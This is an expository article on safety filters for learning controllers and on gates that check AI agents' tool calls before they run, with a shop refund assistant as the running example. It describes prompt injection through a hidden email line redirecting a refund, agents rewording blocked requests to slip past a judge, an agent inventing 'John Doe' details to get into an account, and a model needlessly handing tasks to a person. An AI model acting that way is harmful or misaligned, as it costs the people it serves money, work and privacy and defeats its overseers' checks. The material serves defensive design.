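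A penalty can be preferable to a hard mask for three reasons. The check that flags forbidden actions may rest on a forecast that is sometimes wrong, and a mask would then rule out the right action. The check may also forbid every action at once. The agent could still rank the actions by penalty, but a mask would leave it none to choose from, so the designer has to supply a fallback action. Finally, an agent that trains only behind a mask is never penalized for the forbidden action, so it has not learned to avoid that action if the mask later fails.

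### Instructions and safety training

A language model also chooses by probability. It scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Safety training, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and following rules, shifts those probabilities permanently, while an instruction in the prompt shifts them only as long as it stays there. Each works like a finite penalty, but nobody has set its size, and it varies with the rest of the text.

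This fits Ying and colleagues' tests, in which agents sometimes broke rules they could still read. Models can also overlook an instruction late in a long run that is still in the prompt.

A Lagrangian trainer measures the cost and adjusts λ. The shop's owner writes "never refund more than the customer paid" but gets no measurement unless she runs trial conversations and counts the violations herself. Even then, she learns only the average violation rate. If the assistant breaks the rule in one trial out of 100, it may do so at random or every time a customer uses a particular phrase. In the second case, anyone who finds the phrase can repeatedly get refunds larger than what they paid.

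For this kind of agent, the closest equivalent to a mask is a restricted tool, such as the refund tool with no amount field. The model may still write a request for some other amount, but the request will have no effect.

### Whether to train when there is already a gate

The main reason to do both is that gates miss some violations. The shop's gate, with a 10% miss rate, let through 5 of the 50 violating calls in a year. If better instructions or training cut the violating calls to 10, only 1 would get through, assuming the gate still catches the same share. That assumption may not hold if the owner trains the agent on the gate's own refusals, because the agent learns to avoid refusals and isn't penalized for violations the gate misses. The penalty should be based on something else, such as an audit of completed refunds.

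Some gates also depend on the policy to propose safe alternatives. The gate in Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues' *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each leads and filters out the unsafe ones. If it samples ten actions and each has a 20% chance of being safe, all ten will be unsafe about 11% of the time, and the system will need a fallback. If each has a 60% chance, that happens about once in 10,000 steps. Partly for this reason, Kwon and colleagues also train the policy to avoid unsafe regions. They keep the filter because training can't ensure safety once conditions differ from those in training.

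Training is poorly suited to limits that change often. The owner can lower a $100 daily cap in the gate to $80 in a minute, but a model trained to respect the $100 cap would need retraining. Training is also a poor choice where tightening the limit destroys the reward, as on the hazard course, or where a mask can remove the action outright. For the shop, which can't retrain its model anyway, the sensible minimum is to state each rule in the system message and let the gate enforce it. Each instruction adds only a few words, and the gate doesn't have to catch any bad refund that the assistant never proposes.

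## Filtering actions in robots, vehicles and medical devices

A gate for a moving machine has to predict where an action leads, beyond just the next moment, whereas a gate for refunds compares numbers already in the shop's records. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) one metre from a wall would pass a collision check, because it hasn't hit anything yet. But if its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, it needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at 19.6 m/s.

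The filter had to act 24 m earlier, while the car could still stop. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on controllers that learn from data, defines safety through sets of recoverable states. Every state in such a set is within the limits, and at least one available action leads from it to another state in the set. The car's state is recoverable if its distance to the wall in metres is at least v²/16, where v is its speed in m/s. One metre from the wall, the car can still stop if it is travelling at 4 m/s or less. A filter that allows only actions that stay inside the set always has a safe action available, as long as its model of the machine is right.

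A computer can find the largest such set by working backwards. It starts with the states that break a limit, adds every state from which no action avoids them, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. For continuous motion, this method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It rules out little of the safe region, but it needs a grid over the variables that describe the machine, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, while an aircraft described by eight variables needs 10¹⁶. Designers therefore look for methods that need less computation to keep the machine recoverable.

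### Shields built from logical rules

One way is to do the backward calculation on a very coarse model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and a rough description of everything the surroundings might do. Its example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When open, the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

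A program turns this into a game with 602 states, in which the controller sets the valve and the environment sets the flow to any value the description allows. The program keeps only the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, so a valve opened at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100 before it may close again. The program built this shield in under a second because it works from the rules and the rough description, not every detail of the real system.

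A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method works with a policy that has already been trained without a shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

The shield's guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as described. If a rise in mains pressure lets in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 takes the tank to 102. The shield is built to treat any behaviour outside the description as a win for the controller, so from then on it permits every action. Anyone who deploys a shield should have an alarm and a separate fallback that trigger when this happens.

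A shield that assumes the worst at every step can also forbid nearly every action when dangers are possible but unlikely. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead caps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The shield calculates the lowest achievable risk from every state and gives the agent a risk budget. Suppose a robot's budget is 5%, and a corridor leads to an empty room with 90% probability and to a crowded one with 10%. If the lowest achievable risk is 1% in the empty room and 30% in the crowded one, taking the corridor carries a risk of at least 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so the robot may take it. If the crowded room's lowest risk were 50%, the corridor's would be 5.9%, which exceeds the budget. The cap holds during and after training, but the designer needs a finite model with the true probabilities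 of the transitions that matter for safety.

Without such a model, a shield can score only the next step or two, which brings back the problem of the car and the wall. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. Small risks also accumulate, so ten steps that are each 99% safe make a manoeuvre that is only about 90% safe. Their method learns from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to end without a violation.

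On the larger of two simulated city maps, an agent that learned these estimates alongside its policy committed 87% fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, and 83% fewer than one trained with a Lagrangian method. Learning the estimates beforehand brought violations close to zero. However, the tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, and a learned estimate is least reliable when the agent has little experience. *ProSh* (2025) has the same weakness, because its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate. To cover early training, it proposes a safety margin that adapts to that accuracy.

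### Barrier functions

For smooth motion, designers often use a control barrier function. It gives each state a number h that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. In the version for controllers that act in steps, Schoellig and colleagues require that

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state)),

where α determines how much of the remaining h one step may use up. If the requested action meets this condition, the filter passes it. If not, the filter applies the closest action that does.

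Suppose a delivery robot is 20 m from a person and must stay at least 5 m away. Then h is the distance minus 5, which is 15. Let h shrink by at most 20% a second, so its next value must be at least 0.8 × 15 = 12. The agent asks to close 5 m in the next second, which would bring h down to 10, and the filter cuts this to 3 m. If the agent keeps pushing, it gets 2.4 m in the following second and 1.92 m in the one after. The robot gets ever closer to the 5 m line without crossing it. (This robot can choose a new speed every second. For a car with momentum, h would also have to subtract the braking distance.)

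Suppose the ground is wet, and each second the robot slides 1 m closer to the person than its model predicts. After one second h is 15 − 3 − 1 = 11, and after two it is 0.8 × 11 − 1 = 7.8.

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h without slip | 15 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| h with 1 m of slip | 15 | 11 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

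The robot breaks the limit at the seventh step, although the filter has applied its rule correctly every time.

An extra margin of 5 m prevents this. If the designer sets the filter's minimum distance to 10 m, the robot may close 0.2 × (h − 5) = 0.2h − 1 metres a second, where h still measures the distance beyond the real 5 m limit. This is 1 m less than before, which cancels the slip, so h follows the upper row of the table. A slip of 2 m is 1 m more than this margin cancels, so h follows the lower row and turns negative at the seventh step again. In general, the margin has to equal the slip divided by the permitted rate, which is 1/0.2 = 5 m for the first slip and 2/0.2 = 10 m for the second.

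The margin leaves the robot less space to work in, because on dry ground it now never comes closer than 10 m. The margin also works only if the robot can reverse, since a robot that can only stop would slide through any margin if the slip went on long enough. Below 10 m the robot has to back away, at almost 1 m a second as it nears the 5 m line.

Robust barrier functions build this kind of allowance into the condition. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) covers disturbances up to a known size and notes that designing for the worst case requires more cautious actions than would be needed if the true system were known. Often the maximum size of the disturbance is unknown. In *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues add a resistance-like term that works without a known bound, then use an estimate of the current disturbance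 to recover some of the lost performance. They tested the method in simulation, including on adaptive cruise control. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) addresses disturbances that may be unbounded.

A filter can also set its margin from its past prediction errors. Kwon and colleagues do this with conformal prediction for robots whose friction or mass may change. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The basic method guarantees this rate only if the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so they use a version that adjusts as new errors arrive, although a robot that drives onto ice for the first time still has only errors from dry ground.

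### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

It is hard to write down a function h that respects the limited turning power of a fast aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate it in flight instead. Their software keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The value of h is the smallest clearance along that turn, provided the aircraft can complete it. The filter then blends two commands:

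command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set and falls towards 0 further inside. If the pilot demands 4 g, the backup calls for 1 g and λ is 0.8, the aircraft receives a command for 1.6 g.

They flew the system on a modified F-16 in September 2024 and believe it was the first barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force, sometimes several at once. The aircraft always stayed within the altitude and airspace limits, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the simple lag in the model. Fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the true rate of altitude or airspace violations were 19% per test and the tests were independent, 14 tests without one would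 still occur about one time in twenty.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, as λ swung between the pilot's command and the backup's. Near the floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary. The team chose not to use stronger blending, which would have reduced the bobbing but taken more control away from the pilot. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that blending can also make conflicting commands cancel each other, so half of "turn left" plus half of "turn right" becomes straight on. The F-16 filter allows for this by giving the backup full control at the boundary.

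### Filters that plan an escape

A predictive safety filter checks actions by planning ahead, so it doesn't need a formula for the recoverable states. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for a plan that obeys the limits at every step and ends in a state already known to be safe, which for the car means standing still. If such a plan can begin with the requested action, the filter allows that action. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that can begin such a plan.

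The length of the filter's plan limits what the agent may do. Suppose the filter plans ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and the car can stop within that second only from 8 m/s or less. The filter then holds the car to 8 m/s even on an empty road. To allow 20 m/s, it has to plan 25 steps and solve this larger problem every 0.1 seconds. For linear motion with simple limits, this is a standard problem that computers solve reliably. For most real vehicles it is harder, and Jäger and colleagues warn that a designer then struggles to guarantee an answer in time.

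If the search fails, the filter follows the rest of its last plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the same rule. If the car has carried out the first step of a 25-step plan and the next search finds no new plan, the remaining 24 steps still bring it to a stop.

The old plan is safe only if the car is where the model expected it to be. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reports that sensor noise and unmodelled motion often leave predictive methods with no plan that satisfies every limit. To address this, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a second planning problem that permits violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and following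 that solution leads the system back to states where the original filter works.

Medical devices also need to look ahead, because insulin acts slowly and doses can build up. Kwon and colleagues tested a shield on unseen patients. It pairs the policy's most likely doses with every available meal size, forecasts glucose for each pair, and penalises any pair whose forecast leaves the safe range. The clinical lower limit is 70 mg/dL, but the shield uses 80 to allow for forecast errors. When the current reading is below 60, it blocks all insulin and calls for fast-acting carbohydrates, whatever the forecast.

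The forecasting check is switched off for blood sugar readings between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise in that range had made the shield recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. This stops the over-reaction, but it leaves the policy unsupervised between 60 and 70, when the patient already has low blood sugar.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers, one that performs well but has no safety guarantee and one that is simple enough to verify. A monitor decides which is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation, and the switching rule must be redesigned for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it for learned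 controllers that nobody can fully verify, which would be in charge only while the safety conditions hold. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from steering to perception and lets the learned and verified parts cooperate more closely. Earlier work used communication between the two parts to avoid needless switching.

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a parcel robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. Before the robot drove, their software worked out the positions and headings from which a backup controller could return to the path without leaving that band. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the backup. While the robot drives, a monitor predicts where the requested action would put it. The action goes ahead if at least one backup could recover from there. Otherwise, a backup takes over until the robot is close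 to the path again.

The monitor was tested by reversing the main controller's steering commands. The safety proof is sound for a robot that doesn't slip. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs. With the same look-ahead, it strayed by up to 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, and the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m.

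Looking ten steps ahead kept the simulated robot within the limit. On the real robot, ten steps were enough with either of two backup settings alone, but when the system could switch between them, 3 of 43 interventions ended in violations. With fifteen steps, every deviation stayed below 0.69 m. A longer look-ahead makes the backup take over sooner, as the delivery robot's extra 5 m does. Jäger and colleagues chose the length by experiment and would prefer to include slip and delays in the safety analysis itself. In the last test, a neural network trained on human driving completed three runs on an urban track with a twelve-step look-ahead. Excluding the start and finish, the backup intervened about once per run, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 m.

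### Choosing a design

| Design | Model needed | Computing time | What makes it overcautious | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical shield | Rough, finite description of all the surroundings might do | Up to 2 seconds to build in Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, then a quick lookup | Treats every described possibility as if it will happen | Another allowed action |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | Effort to find h, then a small calculation per step | h often covers only part of the recoverable set | Closest action that meets the condition |
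| Predictive filter | Equations of motion and a small set known to be safe | A planning problem at every step | Short plans and margins for error | Rest of the last valid plan |
| Simplex | Equations of motion under the backup controller | 100 minutes per setting beforehand, then 0.03 ms per decision, for Jäger and colleagues | Limited to states from which the backup can recover | The backup controller |

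The rules often determine whether to use a logical shield or a barrier function. A logical shield suits a rule such as "the valve must stay open for three seconds", because a shield's rules can refer to sequences of events. A barrier function suits a limit on distance or altitude, provided someone can find a valid h, which is often the hardest part of the job for a nonlinear machine with limited power.

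The processor also matters, because predictive filters need little preparation but a lot of computing while the machine runs, whereas Simplex needs more preparation and less computing during operation. Average decision times can mislead. Over 81,749 decisions, Jäger and colleagues' monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst case, nearly 150 times as long. That still fits easily into the robot's 50-millisecond control period, but a predictive filter that normally uses half its period would overrun it if its decision time rose by the same factor.

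The fallback also has to suit the machine. A parcel robot can hand full control to its fallback and lose a few seconds. Singletary and colleagues consider such a switch disruptive in an aircraft, so their system normally leaves the pilot partial control. It also combines methods, using simulations of a backup manoeuvre to get its barrier function.

### How failures show in the logs

All four designs fail when the model is wrong, but the error can show up in the logs before any limit is exceeded, provided the filter records both the next state it predicted and the state that followed. For the delivery robot, the filter predicted an h of 12 after the first second and measured 11. An alarm set to go off when the prediction is wrong by half a metre would have sounded six seconds before the robot broke the limit. Most of the other warning signs depend on the design.

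With a logical shield, the warning sign is an observation that the shield's description of the environment rules out, such as a tank gaining 3 litres in a second. This needs an immediate response because the shield no longer restricts the agent.

A barrier filter can fail by chattering, when small fluctuations near the boundary switch the correction on and off. This makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. In the log, the applied action jumps back and forth between the requested action and the corrected one. The F-16's log showed milder chattering as swings in λ. A barrier filter can also find that no action satisfies its condition, for instance if two limits conflict or the machine lacks the power to meet them. The log should record this as a filter failure, not as an ordinary correction.

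The figures to watch for a predictive filter are how often its search fails or finishes late, and how many steps in a row it takes from an old plan. One failed search is harmless if the model is accurate, but after ten in a row, a car that replans ten times a second has driven for a full second on a plan made for conditions that may have changed.

Frequent handovers in a Simplex log suggest that the main controller is poor or that the monitor is too cautious. One of Jäger and colleagues' handovers was a false alarm that lasted a single control step. It happened because the planned path jumped when the navigation software recalculated it. A violation with no handover before it suggests that the monitor didn't check far enough ahead or misjudged the situation. Jäger and colleagues' monitor estimated the curve of the path from nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints smoothed out noise but could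 hide a sharp bend.

None of these records would reveal a constant sensor error. If the delivery robot's sensor reads every distance 2 m too long, the error cancels when the filter compares one reading with the next, so all its predictions match the readings. The log shows the robot slowing down correctly as it approaches the 5 m line, but the robot actually ends up 3 m from the person. Only an independent measurement of the distance would reveal the error.

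## Checking an AI agent's tool calls before they run

A gate for the shop's assistant has to find the right facts in the shop's records and compare them with the exact call that is about to run. Suppose the customer with the broken $40 kettle writes that it cost $60, and the assistant proposes a $60 refund. The gate then goes through six steps:

1. Intercept the call. The harness hands the request to the gate instead of the payment tool, and nothing runs until the gate answers.
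2. Resolve the arguments into the values the tool will act on. "The kettle order" becomes order 1187, and 6,000 becomes $60 because the payment tool counts in cents.
3. Fetch the facts from a source the assistant can't write to. The order record gives the price as $40, and the payment records show no earlier refund.
4. Evaluate every rule that mentions refunds. Here 0 + 60 is more than 40, so the refund rule fails.
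5. Decide. One failed rule is enough to refuse the call, however many others it passes.
6. Log the proposed call, the facts, the rule and the decision, and add the result if the call ran.

The gate has to check the exact call that will run. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds each call with its inputs filled in, checks it, and only then runs it. The system keeps an index of which rules mention which tool, so it checks a refund call against only the refund rules. The check compares plain values and takes almost no time relative to a model's reply.

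Looking up facts itself protects a gate from false claims. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on a simulated airline. In one task, the customer lies about when he booked to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The gate took the booking time from the database, not from the customer. The agent got this task right in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

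The running total of refunds has to include payments still in progress. If the assistant sends two $40 refunds for the same order at once, and the gate doesn't count a refund until the payment company confirms it, both pass because the total is still zero. The gate should add each $40 as soon as it allows the call and subtract it only if the payment definitely fails. After a timeout, the $40 should stay in the total, because the money may have gone out before the connection dropped.

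### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a gate can't finish its check because the order database is down or the gate's own code crashes. It can then let the call through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open and record the error, so that a bug in a gate doesn't stop legitimate work. That is reasonable in a simulation, where a wrong refund costs nothing.

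Suppose the shop's price lookup fails on 0.5% of the assistant's 50,000 consequential calls a year, or 250 calls. Failing closed would delay about one call every working day, while failing open would let all 250 run unchecked. At the assistant's usual rate of 50 violations per 50,000 calls, the unchecked calls would include one violation every four years on average, so failing open looks harmless.

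But that estimate assumes lookup failures and violations are unrelated. When the database is down, the assistant can't look up the price either and may guess it. And anyone who discovers that a malformed order number crashes the gate can switch it off at will. So refunds and emails should fail closed, while lookups that change nothing and reveal nothing private can fail open.

### The refund rule in three systems

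AgentSpec is a rule language for language-model agents. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), its rules consist of triggers, predicates and enforcement actions. In outline, the shop's refund rule would be:

- trigger: the assistant calls refund(order k, amount v)
- predicate: refunds already sent on k, plus v, exceed the price of k
- enforcement: block the call

ActGov has a different main purpose, which is to stop prompt injection, where text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, reduce every proposed call to a set of records, each with a short list of possible values. The sum in the refund rule would become a single yes-or-no record, which ordinary code fills in. Other records state where each argument came from, for instance the user's request, untrusted content or the model's own invention. With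 a record for each, the shop's rules could be:

- deny if the total would exceed the price
- deny if the account to be paid came from untrusted content
- require approval if the model made the account up

The second of these stops an attack that the refund rule alone would allow. If a customer's email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send the $40 to a stranger's account, the amount is correct but the destination is wrong. Denials and approval requirements take priority over any rule that allows the call.

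A language model fills in some of the records, including where an argument came from. The rules always give the same answer for the same records, but the gate can still be wrong if the model fills in a record wrongly. In tests with four agent models on one set of office and shopping tasks, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs without a defence and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. ActGov's effect on unattacked tasks varied by model. One model completed 66.7% of them with or without ActGov, while another fell from 76.7% to 60%. When the researchers reused rules developed on a different set of tasks, the second model completed only 10%, so a shop couldn't simply copy another company's rules.

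Soteria, He and colleagues' system, writes rules as logical formulas over all the calls in a run. The refund rule becomes:

for every refund c, there is an earlier lookup c′ of the same order such that amount(c) ≤ price(c′) − refunded(c′).

Here refunded(c′) is the amount that the shop's records show as already refunded when the lookup ran. The term is needed because the formula covers only the current run, and last week's refund was made in an earlier one. Two $40 refunds after a single lookup would still both satisfy the formula, so the owner would also need a rule that no run contains two refunds on the same order.

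Soteria also checks a plan before the agent does anything. A model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, and a program verifier tests whether every path through it obeys the rules. For example, He and colleagues describe a plan that cancels a flight reservation after checking its age but not whether the passenger has already flown. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the broken rule, and the model tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. Whether or not a plan passes completely, a monitor still checks each call before it runs.

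Checking whole plans partly overcomes the limit on what gates can enforce, because a verifier can reject any plan that omits the confirmation after a payment. The agent may still depart from the plan. Soteria's strict mode allows only the planned calls, but it also blocks harmless unplanned ones, such as looking up a second reservation the customer asked about.

### What agents do after a refusal

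Refusing a tool call prevents the violation but leaves the customer's problem unsolved. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from refusals in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations. In the ungated version, the model's calls ran immediately. In the two gated versions, the same model acted in turn as planner, actor and verifier, and the verifier could send a call back with a reason. In one of the gated versions, the verifier also had the written policy rules.

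The verifier intercepted up to 94% of violating calls, but safe success, where the agent finishes the task correctly without any violations, stayed below 5% in most settings. Without the gate it was between 0% and 2.6%, so the gate didn't cause the low rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models, overall success on the retail tasks was 21.2% without a gate and 21.5% with the stricter one, and nearly all of those successes were unsafe.

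The verifier's instructions probably explain how it could stop 94% of violating calls and still leave so many unsafe successes. This model's most common violation, which an audit found in 94% of its retail runs, was using data it had invented or had no source for. In one ungated run, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier would have approved this search, because it was told to approve every customer search, since the agent uses them to establish identity. Sah and colleagues suggest using code to check that each identifier appeared earlier in the session.

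After a block, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks. The study reports almost no recovery from safety rejections in retail, but for this model that result is based on only three cases. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal, even if it was still a violation. Only 28 runs reached that point and only one of them succeeded, so this rule barely affected the results. It would be dangerous in the shop, because an assistant that proposed the $60 refund three times could send it.

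The gated agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, went from about 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per airline task. Since long series of rejections were rare, most of the extra tokens must come from running a planner and a verifier at every turn, whether or not they find a problem.

Reddy and colleagues got a better result with much simpler gates. They wrote four short programs that read the airline's database before a call changes it. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flight status permit it. The gates add no model calls. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and in a repeat with three times as many runs it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

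Blocking can raise success because these benchmarks score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. In the ungated runs, 78% of failures left a wrong database and gave no error message. Once the agent has cancelled a ticket it shouldn't have, it can't undo that later. If the gate stops the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer, and sometimes that is all the task requires.

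Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which at least one gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rise on the other tasks was small enough to be chance. All 161 calls that the cancellation gate refused were real violations, but only 2 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate refused were. The agent didn't always recover after a refusal. On one task it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

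He et al. report the largest gains. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria completed tasks without breaking a rule 1.7 times as often, on average, as the best alternative in each comparison, and it had no violations. The alternatives included no guardrail, a model that judges each call, and AgentSpec.

The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Soteria's lead over AgentSpec in task success is also uncertain for some models. In five repeat runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec in 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec let through about four violations per run of 50 tasks.

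### Why the three results differ

The table compares the airline results, counting every completed task whether or not the agent broke a rule on the way.

| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the call | The agent's own model, with a different prompt | Code that reads the database | Code that applies formal rules to the record of calls |
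| What the agent gets after a block | A reason, and acceptance after three rejections | A reason | A reason and the rest of its plan |
| Agent model | GPT-OSS-20B | gpt-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Completed without a gate | 22.7% | 29.6% | 48% |
| Completed with it | 23.3% | 42.0% | 60% |
| Extra cost | 2.8 times the tokens | No model calls | 4 times the price |

The first difference is the quality of the check. A small model that misreads the policy as an agent will probably misread it as a verifier too, whereas a program that subtracts two dates doesn't depend on the model. *Think Before You Act* gives some direct evidence from JevAct, a system that combines code with a separate model that answers fixed questions about the conversation. In a single trial on airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72%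 with both. The agent and judge together used only about a fifth more tokens than the ungated agent, not counting the drafts that the gate sent back.

A gate's effect also depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. Soteria's agent has a plan that shows which steps remain. With a verified plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, 38% without a violation. With the monitor added, it still completed 62%, all without violations, because it generally found a permitted way to finish after a call was blocked.

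Some of Soteria's gain came from getting the agent to make required changes, which a gate that can only refuse calls can't do. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 was often too cautious on the retail tasks. It made only 57% of the required changes, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a person. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when, and the model's success rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

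The studies also used different models. Sah and colleagues tested small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and acknowledge that larger ones may recover better. Reddy and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On tasks where a gate fired, success rose by 19 points with gpt-4o-mini and by 33 points with the stronger gpt-5.2, though they ran the gpt-5.2 test only once.

None of the gains is certain to carry over to another company's tools. In the simulated retailer, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, Reddy and colleagues' gates didn't help. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, and a bug in a gate had blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. Soteria's planning made the customer-service conversations 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive, because it writes a new plan at every turn. On long file and document tasks it was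 cheaper than no guardrail, but the best model then completed 18.6% of tasks instead of 30.2%. (Most of that 30.2% involved violations, and only 11.6% of tasks were completed without one.)

For the shop, this favours starting with code checks inside the refund tool or just in front of it. A planner is worth adding only if the assistant often gets stuck or breaks rules about the order of steps.

### A block changes what the agent proposes next

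Ray proves that the owner can't, in general, predict all this from logs of ungated runs. She could work out which calls the gate would have refused and subtract the violations it would have caught, but the logs don't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal.

His proof uses two systems that run for two steps. Without a gate, they behave identically, and the judge has the same error rates on both. If the gate blocks the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A gate that must stop every violation therefore has to intervene once in the first system and twice in the second. The owner cannot work out which system she has from ungated runs and judge scores.

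Retries can make a large difference. Suppose the gate's judge misses 10% of harmful calls, and an assistant tries to email a customer's address to a stranger. If the assistant gives up after one refusal, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it rewords the email after each refusal and tries up to five times in total, it succeeds 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, assuming each wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge. The ungated logs don't show whether an assistant would retry, because the first email always went out.

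Ray also ran a small agent on tasks containing injected instructions, with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs without a gate and in 4 with a strict one. The strict gate stopped 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate stopped 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed.

Ray then compared 389 of the cases one by one. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 22 succeeded only in the gated run. With the strict gate, the figures were 34 and 5. An estimate from ungated logs can only subtract attacks that the gate would have blocked, so it would have missed the 22 and 5 that succeeded only in the gated runs. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent can behave differently on a second run even when no gate fires. Ray takes them as evidence that a block can lead the agent to take different actions that end in a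 violation.

The effect can also be beneficial. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, agents went on to finish tasks that they would otherwise have spoiled. Replaying past work is still useful for finding false blocks before the gate goes live. To estimate how many violations and completed tasks there will be, the owner has to run the same trial conversations with the gate on and off, and let the assistant see the refusals.

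### What to tell the agent

The refusal message is the gate's main influence on the agent's next proposal. For the $60 refund, it could read:

> The $60 refund on order 1187 was refused because refunds on an order may not exceed its price. The order record shows a price of $40 and no earlier refunds, so you may refund up to $40. If the customer disputes the price, refer the case to the owner. Do not send this request again.

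The facts and their source matter because the assistant believed the customer's figure of $60. If it learned only that the refund broke a rule, it might try $55. Giving it the permitted alternative means it doesn't have to search for one. Similarly, when an agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the passenger has flown, Soteria's message identifies the missing check and includes an instruction to run it first.

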